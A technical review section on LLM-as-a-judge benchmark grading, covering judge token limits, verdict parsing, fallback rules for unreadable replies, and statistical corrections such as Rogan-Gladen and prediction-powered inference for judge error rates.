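The main experiment on judge reply length comes from Laddha and colleagues, who had 16 small judges (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) grade text-only answers with replies limited to either 10 or 8,192 tokens. The questions came from three mathematics datasets, two science datasets and three "general" datasets, which test completing a scene description, working out what a pronoun refers to, and avoiding popular misconceptions. Two tested models each answered all 32,412 questions, so each judge gave 64,824 verdicts under each limit.

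Each judge received the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer. To decide which verdicts were right, the researchers used a program that compares numbers, formulas or option letters. The table shows the accuracy of six judges in percent. The mathematics and general columns are each a simple average over three datasets.

| Judge | All, 10 tokens | All, 8,192 | Mathematics, 10 | Mathematics, 8,192 | General, 10 | General, 8,192 |
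|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.6 | 87.2 | 95.9 | 93.3 | 86.5 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.5 | 87.9 | 96.4 | 93.8 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.6 | 87.8 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 74.8 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.8 | 83.7 | 94.1 | 92.0 | 83.4 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.5 | 86.6 | 95.9 | 94.4 | 58.7 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2 | 65.5 | 38.0 | 67.0 | 47.2 | 63.3 |

Thirteen of the 16 judges ran at both token limits. Eight of the 13 were more accurate with the short reply on mathematics, and eight were more accurate with the long reply on the general questions. Laddha and colleagues conclude that the type of question, rather than the judge's ability, determines whether reasoning helps.

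Their results suggest that a judge's ability matters too. All five judges that did better with reasoning on mathematics have 3 billion parameters or fewer. On the general questions, reasoning helped most when a judge's short verdicts had been poor, while Phi-4, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B changed by less than a point. Reasoning seems to help judges that can't reliably compare the two answers without it, but it can make more reliable judges less accurate.

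One way reasoning can lower a judge's accuracy is by leading it to follow the tested model's working. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy as a judge fell from 96.0% with a one-word verdict to 85.5% with reasoning. The new mistakes were mostly on answers with plausible working and a wrong final result. The judge followed the working and accepted the result, although it was instructed to consider only the final answer.

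Reasoning also led to some large gains, even for a fairly capable judge. On WinoGrande, which tests pronoun resolution, Qwen3-4B rose from 71.4% to 94.6%. Laddha and colleagues attribute the gain to the several steps needed to resolve a pronoun. But the judge already had the correct option letter, and Phi-4 reached 93.9% on the same questions with a one-word verdict. The gain probably has more to do with Qwen3-4B's short verdicts than with the difficulty of resolving pronouns.

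The two settings differed in more than their token limits. At 10 tokens, the judge was asked for one word, while at 8,192 it was asked for an explanation followed by a verdict in a marked box. For the Qwen3 judges, the long setting also turned on a built-in reasoning mode and raised the temperature from 0 to 0.6. The experiment is therefore a good comparison of quick and reasoned verdicts, but it provides little evidence about the effect of cutting a reply short. At 10 tokens, more than 99.9% of replies from judges with at least 3 billion parameters were readable. Cut-offs would be more likely at intermediate limits such as 64 or 256 tokens, which the researchers leave for future work.

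A ten-token limit cut off the three judges that always reason before answering, all of them versions of Phi-4. They used all ten tokens on reasoning and never reached a verdict, so Laddha and colleagues tested them only at 8,192 tokens, where the best scored 88.8%. A benchmark maker could easily cause the same problem by replacing a retired judge with a newer reasoning model and keeping the old limit.

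A judge that accepted every answer would be about 68% accurate, because about 68% of the tested models' answers were right, judging by their published scores. Llama 3.2 1B did worse than that at both token limits. Unreadable replies explain little of this, since its accuracy on readable ones was 46% and 67%. For the three best judges with one-word verdicts, 60–65% of the mistakes were wrong answers accepted as right. For Phi-4, this works out to accepting roughly 20% of wrong answers and rejecting about 6% of right ones.

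The true figures may be better than that. HellaSwag, the scene-completion dataset, supplied nearly a third of the verdicts, and the strongest judges all scored between 79% and 80% on it at either token limit. Laddha and colleagues attribute this to the common sense the questions require. But a judge that has been given the correct option letter shouldn't need much common sense, and it would be odd for different judges to fail equally often. The checking program may have misread some of the tested models' answers and counted correct verdicts as mistakes.

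Short verdicts are cheaper than reasoned ones, but probably by less than the factor of nearly 800 that the paper gives for mathematics. That figure holds only if every reasoned reply uses all 8,192 tokens and the prompt costs almost nothing. If the prompt and the reasoning were 300 tokens each, and output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, a ten-token verdict would cost a bit less than a quarter as much as a reasoned one.

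### Finding the verdict in the reply

After the judge replies, a scoring program has to find the verdict in the reply. If it can't, the result is a parse failure. Searching for a word can misread the verdict, because "incorrect" contains "correct", and "unknown" and "cannot" both contain "no".

Laddha and colleagues used a program that tries six rules in order. It looks for:

1. a verdict in the requested box
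2. a verdict in bold type
3. a label such as "verdict:"
4. a reply that begins with "correct" or "incorrect"
5. a sentence such as "the solution is correct"
6. the last "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text

If one rule finds several matches, the program takes the last, assuming that a judge ends with its final decision. This works for complete replies but can lead the program to misread one that was cut off. If the limit stops a judge after "this would be correct if the question asked for", the sixth rule records an acceptance. As described, that rule would also read "not correct" as "correct". A high share of readable replies therefore doesn't guarantee that the program read them correctly. Checking a sample by hand, especially verdicts found by the last rule, would show how often the program misreads replies.

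Ratings can be misread in the same way. The tool documented in *LLM judge* asks for a whole number from 1 to 5, allows 16 tokens for the reply and takes the first digit in that range as the rating. If the judge starts with "The answer names 2 of the 3 objects", the tool records a rating of 2.

Some formats are much easier for judges to follow than others. Biskupski and Kleber tested their 37 models on four formats, using 15 text-only items and a temperature of 0.5. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters could reliably put the verdict in double brackets and could reliably include a valid JSON object somewhere in the reply. Only a few consistently returned the JSON object alone, and results were also inconsistent when models were told to put the verdict at the end. Benchmark makers can avoid many parse failures by searching the whole reply for a marked verdict.

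Even large models don't always format their verdicts correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the leading models of its time, sometimes left out closing brackets or put extra spaces in the labels. Biskupski and Kleber made their program tolerate these errors rather than exclude the model. A stricter program would have made Gemini look like a poor judge because of its formatting errors.

### What to do with an unreadable reply

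If the judge's reply is unreadable, sending an identical request at temperature 0 will usually produce the same reply, so a retry should change something, such as the token limit. Raising the temperature can also help, but the resulting verdicts will include more random variation than the others.

If retries fail, the benchmark maker can count the answer as wrong, leave it out or assign a default. Let a be the share of readable verdicts that are "yes" and u the share of replies that are unreadable. The reported accuracy is then

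$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{count as wrong:}\quad & a(1-u)\\
\text{leave out:}\quad & a\\
\text{count as right:}\quad & a(1-u)+u
\end{aligned}
$$

With 3% of replies unreadable, the three rules give these scores:

| Rule | Weak model (a = 20%) | Middling model (a = 60%) | Strong model (a = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 19.4% | 58.2% | 87.3% |
| Leave out | 20.0% | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| Count as right | 22.4% | 61.2% | 90.3% |

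Scores under the first and last rules always differ by 3 points. They are the lowest and highest scores the judge could have given if every reply had been readable. Counting unreadable replies as wrong lowers the strong model's score by 2.7 points but the weak model's by only 0.6, which narrows the gap between them.

The rule for handling unreadable verdicts can change a ranking when one model has more of them than another. Suppose model A gets "yes" on 60% of its readable verdicts and model B on 59%, but 6% of A's verdicts are unreadable and only 1% of B's. A leads by one point if unreadable verdicts are left out, but B leads by 58.4% to 56.4% if they count as wrong. A could have more unreadable verdicts because it writes long answers that lead the judge to reason for longer and reach its token limit.

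Leaving replies out is fair only if the missing verdicts would have been similar to the others, and often they wouldn't be. A judge may reason longest about borderline answers, which makes those replies more likely to hit the token limit, and content filters block some subjects more than others. Biskupski and Kleber had to drop three OpenAI models as judges because filters blocked items that appeared to contain illegal or harmful content.

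Current tools and studies handle unreadable verdicts differently. The Video-ChatGPT formula divides by the number of "yes" and "no" verdicts, so a reply with neither is not counted. Laddha and colleagues count an unreadable reply as a mistake by the judge, which makes sense in a study of judges. The tool in *LLM judge* assigns the lowest rating when it finds no digit. Baidu's scoring tool for multimodal answers allows 128 tokens by default and gives an answer all zeros after an error, unless the user sets it to stop. Assigning zeros is convenient for long runs, but it makes a judge's failure look like poor performance by the tested model.

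VLMEvalKit, a widely used toolkit for multimodal benchmarks, uses exact matching instead of a judge if the user hasn't supplied an access key for one. It supports exact matching only for yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Two people who run the same benchmark can therefore grade it by different methods if only one of them has a key.

A default verdict can also create an apparent improvement. Yang and colleagues had two judges debate which of two text responses was better, for up to three rounds. When Qwen3-1.7B debated with the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final decision. But the program recorded every unreadable first-round reply as a vote for response A, and it kept the previous verdict after failures in later rounds. If many first-round replies were unreadable, some of the gain came from replacing arbitrary votes with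 real ones. Yang and colleagues couldn't check this because they hadn't saved the raw replies, so they don't treat the gain as evidence that debate works. They recommend reporting the share of readable replies and the fallback rule along with the scores.

### Verdicts that contradict their scores

A readable reply can still contradict itself. *MovieChat*, which used the Video-ChatGPT format, found that GPT-3.5 sometimes returned "yes" with a score of 0 or "no" with a score of 5. Changing the prompt did not fix this. *MovieChat* then checked the results by hand and kept only those in which the verdict and the score agreed. It filtered the verdicts of a second judge, Anthropic's Claude, in the same way.

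The judging prompt specifies a whole-number score, but its example reply has a score of 4.8. This small inconsistency probably doesn't explain a "yes" with a 0, though it can't help a judge that has trouble with the format.

Removing the contradictory replies changes the sample. Suppose a judge accepts 600 of 1,000 answers, and 40 of its replies contradict themselves. Accuracy falls from 60% to 58.3% if all 40 pair a "yes" with a score of 0, and rises to 62.5% if all 40 pair a "no" with a score of 5. The average score moves in the opposite direction. If it was 3.0 before, removing 40 zeros raises it to about 3.1.

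If the filter removes different answers for each tested model, the models are no longer scored on the same questions. *MovieChat* also averages the results of GPT-3.5, Claude and human graders on its long-video benchmark, and the filter may remove different answers for each judge. Publishing the number of removed answers for each model and judge would let readers see how much this matters.

When a judge's verdict and rating contradict each other, it isn't clear which is wrong, so regrading the answer seems better than deleting it. Benchmark makers can also avoid the problem by asking for only one of the two. A rating from 0 to 5 gives a verdict once they choose a cut-off.

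### When the limit cuts off the tested model

The tested model also has a token limit. If the model reaches it before stating an answer, the judge may correctly mark the reply as wrong, even though the model might have given the right answer with a higher limit. This particularly affects models that reason at length.

NVIDIA's configuration for VLMEvalKit allows the tested model 2,048 new tokens by default and passes the judge's settings separately, so raising one limit does not raise the other. Under this default, a reasoning model that needs 3,000 tokens to reach its answer would be cut off before answering, and even a good judge could not correct for that.

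Long answers can cause problems even after the tested model finishes generating them. VLMEvalKit warns that a spreadsheet cell holds at most 32,767 characters and recommends a plain-text format for models with long replies. VLMEvalKit can also separate a model's reasoning from its final answer, so the judge doesn't have to find the answer in pages of text.

The models tested in *SLMJury* had a limit of 1,024 tokens. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the checking program found no final answer in 6.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies. Laddha and colleagues attribute this to unusual formatting, but the limit may also have cut off some of the longer solutions. The paper says in one place that the researchers counted these replies as incorrect and in another that they excluded them, so the effect on the results is uncertain.

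*Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,004 multiple-choice questions about optical illusions and other strange images. Some providers returned no text when a model's output was too long. The researchers allowed up to three retries per question and counted these cases as incorrect. This is reasonable if the benchmark measures whether people get a usable answer, but it understates how well a model perceives the image.

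Hou and colleagues also graded every reply in two ways, with a program that looks for the option letter and with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. On illusions of motion, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.9% with the program and 99.4% with the judge. InternVL3.5-8B, a small reasoning model, scored lower with the judge on color illusions, at 20.7% compared with 33.1% with the program. For the four Qwen models that answered without long reasoning, the two methods gave scores within a point of each other in every category. Each question has one correct letter, so the large gaps must come from how the two methods read the replies, though the scores alone don't show which method was right.

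MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing*, the documentation for a benchmark of medical images, describes a more careful approach. A program first looks for the answer in the expected format. If it finds none, a judge searches the reply and must quote the sentence that contains the answer, so a person can check it. The records separate replies that never state an answer, including those that stopped early, from cases where the program and the judge both failed (about 0.4% of all responses). This prevents failures in the grading software from counting as failures of the tested model.

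## How grading errors distort benchmark results and how to correct them

A judge's false acceptances raise a benchmark score and its false rejections lower it. These effects rarely cancel out, and their net effect depends on how good the tested model is. Simple formulas give the size of the distortion, and human grades for a sample of the answers can correct for much of it. The formulas work for any yes-or-no verdict, with or without an image in the question. Most of the studies that tested them used text-only or pairwise judging, so the error rates in those studies may not apply to multimodal benchmarks.

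### From true accuracy to observed score

Let p be the tested model's true accuracy, meaning the share of its answers that careful human graders would accept. The judge accepts a share 1 − r of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so

$$\text{observed} = (1-r)\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (1-r-f)\,p$$

If a judge rejects a fraction r of correct answers and accepts a fraction f of wrong ones, a model that gets every question wrong still scores f, and each extra point of true accuracy raises the score by 1 − r − f points. With r = 5% and f = 15%, each point adds 0.8, so true accuracies of 40% and 60% appear as 47% and 63%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16.

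The observed score equals the true accuracy p only when p = f/(r + f), which is 75% in this example. The observed score is too high for models below that level and too low for models above it, so a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 91%.

This makes it risky to describe a judge as simply strict or lenient. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) compared Claude 3.5's grades with human grades on 330 answers. The judge denied full credit to 54 right answers, and the published totals imply that it gave full credit to about 21 answers that didn't deserve it. The paper concludes that the reported accuracy of every model is slightly too low. But from these counts, r is about 32% and f about 13%, so a model with a true accuracy of 80% would score about 57%, while one at 20% would score 24%.

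The formula also applies to exact matching. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), exact matching rejected 48 of 115 right answers to open-ended questions and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. At these error rates (r = 42%, f = 0), every score falls to 58% of its true value, and a 20-point gap between two scores shrinks to about 12 points.

Two judges can also err in opposite directions on the same kind of question. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a human check of 100 verdicts from each of three judges on school mathematics problems. Gemma-2-27b made 15 false acceptances and no false rejections, while GPT-4o made 10 false rejections and no false acceptances. All of these errors involved units. Measured accuracy was therefore 15 percentage points too high on Gemma's sample and 10 too low on GPT-4o's, although the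 two judges agreed on which tested models were better.

### Unequal errors can reverse a ranking

If every tested model faces the same r and f, and r + f is below 100%, the distortion can't change their order, apart from chance. The order can change when the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's:

| | True accuracy | r | f | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 5% | 5% | 59.0% |
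| Model B | 58% | 5% | 20% | 63.5% |

Model B doesn't need a false acceptance rate as high as 20% to take the lead. Anything above about 9.3% is enough.

A judge's error rates can differ between models because the models give different kinds of wrong answers. For example, GPT-3.5 as a judge often accepted a stock apology as correct, which would have raised f for any model that apologized frequently. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) measured such differences for safety ratings. A Gemini 3 judge rated every tested model higher than people did, by 0.36 to 1.08 points. Two models that people rated equally could therefore appear up to 0.72 points apart.

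In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that two judges reversed the ranking of two models on text-only biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were unusually poor at grading Gemma's answers, with 1 − r − f at only 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. They probably graded without the answer key, since MMLU-Pro is multiple choice and a judge with the key should do far better. Reversals this large seem less likely when the judge has a reference answer.

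An audit of image generators in *KnowVis* (2026) found a smaller effect. When people corrected the judge's identified errors for five models, the leading model stayed first and the rest of the order changed only locally. But a comparison of five models can include few close contests, which are the ones grading errors are most likely to reverse.

### Why a larger test set does not help

Adding questions reduces the chance variation in a score but doesn't change the judge's error rates. If true accuracy is 60% and the judge rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 15% of wrong ones, the score settles around 63%.

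| Questions | 95% interval around an observed 63% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60.0% to 66.0% |
| 10,000 | 62.1% to 63.9% |
| 100,000 | 62.7% to 63.3% |

The interval closes in on the wrong number. Averaging repeated gradings has the same limit, because it removes only the random variation between runs.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated this for a judge with r = 10% and f = 30%. They used 1,000 test questions and 21 levels of true accuracy, with 10,000 repetitions. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at the few levels where the two kinds of error roughly cancelled.

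A judge that agrees closely with people can still distort benchmark results. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons with no real difference. A standard significance test should report a difference in 5% of such cases. With yes-or-no verdicts from a strongly biased judge, it did so in about 37%, even though the judge's kappa was 0.81. For ratings on a 1 to 5 scale, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because even a small consistent bias looks statistically significant when a judge makes few random errors.

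### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the formula for p gives the true accuracy:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed} - f}{1 - r - f}$$

With r = 5% and f = 15%, the correction brings observed scores of 47% and 63% back to 40% and 60%. In the ranking example, correcting with each model's own error rates restores A to 60% and B to 58%.

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) presented it as a way to estimate how common a disease is from a test that misses some cases and gives some false alarms. Here, a "yes" verdict corresponds to a positive test, and a right answer corresponds to a person who has the disease.

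To estimate r and f, people grade a sample of answers that the judge has also graded. If they find m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones, then r is the share of the m₁ that the judge rejected and f is the share of the m₀ that it accepted. Both estimates are uncertain, which widens the interval around the corrected score. With s as the observed score on n questions, the standard error is approximately

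$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{1-r-f}\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n} + \frac{p^2\,r(1-r)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}}$$

Suppose the judge accepts 63% of 1,000 answers. People grade another 200 and find 120 right and 80 wrong. The judge rejected 6 of the right answers and accepted 12 of the wrong ones. The corrected score is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of 6.2 points. The raw score's margin was only 3.0 points, but it did not account for the judge's errors. Even with unlimited test questions, the corrected score's margin would still be 4.9 points, because the judge's error rates are estimated from only 200 answers.

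In this example, the judge adds little to the 200 human grades, which alone would estimate the model's accuracy to within 6.8 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when the corrected score is more precise than human grading alone, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. If r and f are equal and the tested model is right half the time, both rates must be below about 15%. With both at 5%, the corrected score is more precise for any true accuracy between about 6% and 94%.

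None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two text responses, was accurate enough to meet this condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another text benchmark. Grading against a reference is usually easier than predicting people's preferences. The error rates of about 2% and 3% that Guo and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 would easily meet the condition, although their sample was small.

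### Choosing the answers that people grade

The simplest sound method is to draw answers at random from each tested model's output. Grading equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers distorts r and f unless benchmark makers adjust for it.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are right, and the judge rejects 5% of right answers (r) and accepts 15% of wrong ones (f). It accepts 630 answers, of which 60 are wrong, and rejects 370, of which 30 are right. If people grade 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers, they will find about 8 false rejections among 99 right answers and 10 false acceptances among 101 wrong ones. Without weighting, these counts give r = 8% and f = 9%, which puts the corrected score near 65% instead of 60%. Weighting each graded answer by the number of answers it represents (6.3 for accepted ones and 3.7 for rejected ones) fixes this.

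Checking only the rejected answers causes a different problem, because it can't find wrong answers that the grader accepted and so can raise a model's score but never lower it. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) took this approach on physics benchmarks. Experts examined apparent model errors and sorted them into real mistakes by the model, mistakes by the grader, and faults in the question or reference answer, which is a useful way to classify disputed answers.

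If people grade against the reference answers, the correction removes only the judge's mistakes. Grading against the image or video also corrects for errors in the reference answers themselves.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per tested model, with 15 as an absolute minimum. Both numbers are low, since 30 grades alone leave a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points. He also recommends grading the same questions for every model in a comparison, and refining the judging prompt on answers outside the human-graded set. A prompt refined on the human-graded answers may fit them especially well, making the judge's errors look rarer than they are.

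When people can control how many right and wrong answers they collect, an equal split is often inefficient. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the shortest interval comes from roughly

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{\text{observed}} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{f}{r}}$$

If a model scores 90% and f is three times r, this means grading about five right answers for every wrong one. False acceptances matter less for such a model because it gives few wrong answers.

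### When the correction fails

Corrections based on few human grades can be imprecise. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues give a medical example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false alarm among 32 uninfected people. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Without that false alarm, it would have raised the estimate to 5.7%. A benchmark maker faces the same problem with only 32 wrong answers to estimate f, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts.

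The correction becomes unreliable when r + f is close to 100%, because the formula's denominator is then close to zero, which magnifies small errors. With r = f = 40%, the denominator is 0.2, so a 2-point chance error in the observed score becomes a 10-point error after correction. At exactly 100%, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts give no information about accuracy and the formula divides by zero.

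The formula can give a corrected accuracy below zero, for example when f is 15% and a model's observed score is 12%. Edwards and colleagues explain that this happens when the assumed error rates don't fit the observed score. The rates may come from too small a sample or from a different kind of answer. Reporting the corrected accuracy as 0% would hide this mismatch.

Benchmark makers can save work by measuring the error rates r and f once and using them for every model, but this can make comparisons between models less accurate. In the earlier example, correcting model B's score with model A's error rates would move it from 63.5% to 65%, further from its true accuracy of 58%.

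Fiedler found the same effect in real data. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points. Negative numbers mean that Gemma is behind.

| | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 31B | Math, Mistral Large | Math, Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
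| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 | −3.7 | −0.8 |

Sharing error rates made the result worse in all four cases. Separate rates helped, but for biology the 95% intervals were about 100 points wide or more, so the estimates were useless. In math, the difference in 1 − r − f between the two tested models could have been due to chance, but the shared correction still failed. A small sample that shows no clear difference between error rates is therefore not enough to justify sharing them.

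### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require estimates of r and f. It measures the judge's average error on a small random sample and subtracts it from the judge's score on the remaining answers:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's score on the rest} - (\text{judge's score on the sample} - \text{human score on the sample})$$

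Suppose a judge grades 1,100 answers from one model, and people also grade 100 of them, chosen at random:

| | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: yes** | 55 | 3 | 58 |
| **Person: no** | 7 | 35 | 42 |
| **Total** | 62 | 38 | 100 |

On the sample, the judge's score is 4 points too high (62% instead of 58%). If the judge accepted 63% of the other 1,000 answers, the PPI estimate is 63 − 4 = 59%. The method works because the sample is random, so the judge's average error should be about the same on the other answers, whatever causes the error.

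The uncertainty comes from both sets of answers. If d is the share of sampled answers on which the judge and the person disagree, b is the judge's average error, n is the number of other answers and m is the size of the sample, then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n} + \frac{d - b^2}{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.63 \times 0.37}{1000} + \frac{0.10 - 0.04^2}{100}} \approx 0.035$$

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the estimate relies on the judge:

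$$\text{estimate} = \text{human score on the sample} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's score on the rest} - \text{judge's score on the sample})$$

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human grades. The best value here is about 0.73, which gives 58 + 0.73 × 1 = 58.7%. These are the results of each method on the same data:

| Method | Estimated accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
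| Judge's verdicts alone | 63.0% | 3.0 points, ignoring the judge's errors |
| 100 human grades alone | 58.0% | 9.7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 59.3% | 8.2 points |
| PPI | 59.0% | 6.8 points |
| PPI++ | 58.7% | 6.3 points |

Arawjo gives a formula for how many human grades such a combination is worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \dfrac{m}{N}\right)}$$

N is the total number of answers, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the example, ρ² is 0.63, so the 100 human grades combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as about 235 human grades alone. In his simulations, a judge became worth using at a ρ² of about 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. When ρ² was below 0.2, the judge added almost nothing.

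If the judge and the person agree on every answer in a small sample of 30, PPI treats the judge as flawless, although the judge's true error rate could be around 10%. Arawjo suggests adding one invented false acceptance and one invented false rejection to the human-graded data for each tested model, and disclosing that they were added.

### How the corrections performed in tests

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods in simulations with 2,000 answers, of which people graded about 20, 100 or 200. The judges were right 60% to 80% of the time. The 90% intervals from all the corrected methods contained the true accuracy about as often as they should, but differed greatly in width. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from ordinary PPI. With the weakest judges, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten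 times as wide as those from PPI++. Chen and colleagues also proved that, in large samples, Rogan-Gladen is never more precise than PPI for a judge that does better than chance.

They then tested the methods on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The human grades were people's choices on 10% of the pairs, or about 40 to 50 pairs. In some comparisons, intervals computed from the judges' raw verdicts never contained the true result. PPI++ intervals were reliable but 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan-Gladen. By the usual formula, 40 to 50 human grades alone would give a 90% interval roughly 23 to 26 points wide, so these weak judges seem to have added nothing useful.

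PPI++ also did better than Rogan-Gladen in Fiedler's comparisons. It correctly put Gemma 3 ahead in biology, but estimated the lead at 14.9 and 13.7 points instead of the true 4.8. In math, it estimated differences of −0.9 and −0.8 points, close to the true +0.3.

Correction can also reveal an improvement that the judge missed. Arawjo simulated a writing tool whose new version produced better but shorter feedback, and a judge that favored long texts. The judge gave both versions almost the same score (a difference of −0.08 points out of 25), even though its agreement with people looked good, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With 15 human grades per version, PPI estimated a gain of 1.43 points, close to the true gain of 1.5.

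The main argument for Rogan-Gladen is that it can still work when the human-graded answers come from an easier or harder set than the one being scored. Suppose the judge rejects 5% of correct answers (r) and accepts 15% of wrong ones (f) for two models, and people grade only the weaker model, whose true accuracy is 40%. The judge overstates that model's accuracy by 7 points. If the other model's observed score is 63%, PPI subtracts the same 7 points and gives 56%, whereas Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 60%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues confirmed this advantage in simulations, but it depends on r and f being the same for both sets of answers.

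For comparing models, PPI++ with a random sample of each model's answers looks like the better default, because the benchmark maker can guarantee random sampling but not equal error rates. Most versions of PPI also assume that earlier results don't influence which answers people grade. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings where earlier comparisons influence the choice of later ones.

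### What a benchmark report should state

According to a survey that Arawjo cites, only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. He and Fiedler both offer reporting checklists. The list below combines their main points with the settings that affect a judge's verdicts.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Judge version | The dated release or exact weights, and when the grading took place |
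| Judging prompt | The full text, including the system message and any graded examples |
| Temperature | The value, and the number of gradings per answer |
| Token limit | Separate limits for the judge and the tested model |
| Fallback rule | How the scoring program treats unreadable replies, and how many each tested model had |
| Saved verdicts | Every candidate answer, the judge's full reply and the verdict read from it |
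| Human checks | For each tested model, how many answers people graded, how the researchers chose them, what the graders saw, and the four counts of agreement and disagreement |
| Score | The raw and corrected scores, the correction method, and an interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge |

A paper can state its fallback rule in one sentence. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a medical benchmark, states that it counts a criterion as not met whenever the grader's output is missing or malformed. Reporting the four counts takes little more space and lets readers calculate r, f, kappa and either correction.

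When a new judge replaces an old one, regrading a small set of saved answers may be enough to detect a large shift. In Sunkavalli's study of essay scoring, regrading the same 20 essays detected four of five changes between judge versions, but detecting the smallest change would have required about 100 essays.

Human checks for every model are the most expensive of these measures. Grading 100 answers from each of 20 models takes 2,000 human grades, which is still too few to tell close competitors apart. If two models' scores each have a margin of 6.3 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 9 points, or somewhat less if people grade the same questions for both. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take about 20 times as many human grades and judge verdicts. Benchmark makers who can't collect that many should report models a point or two apart as tied.
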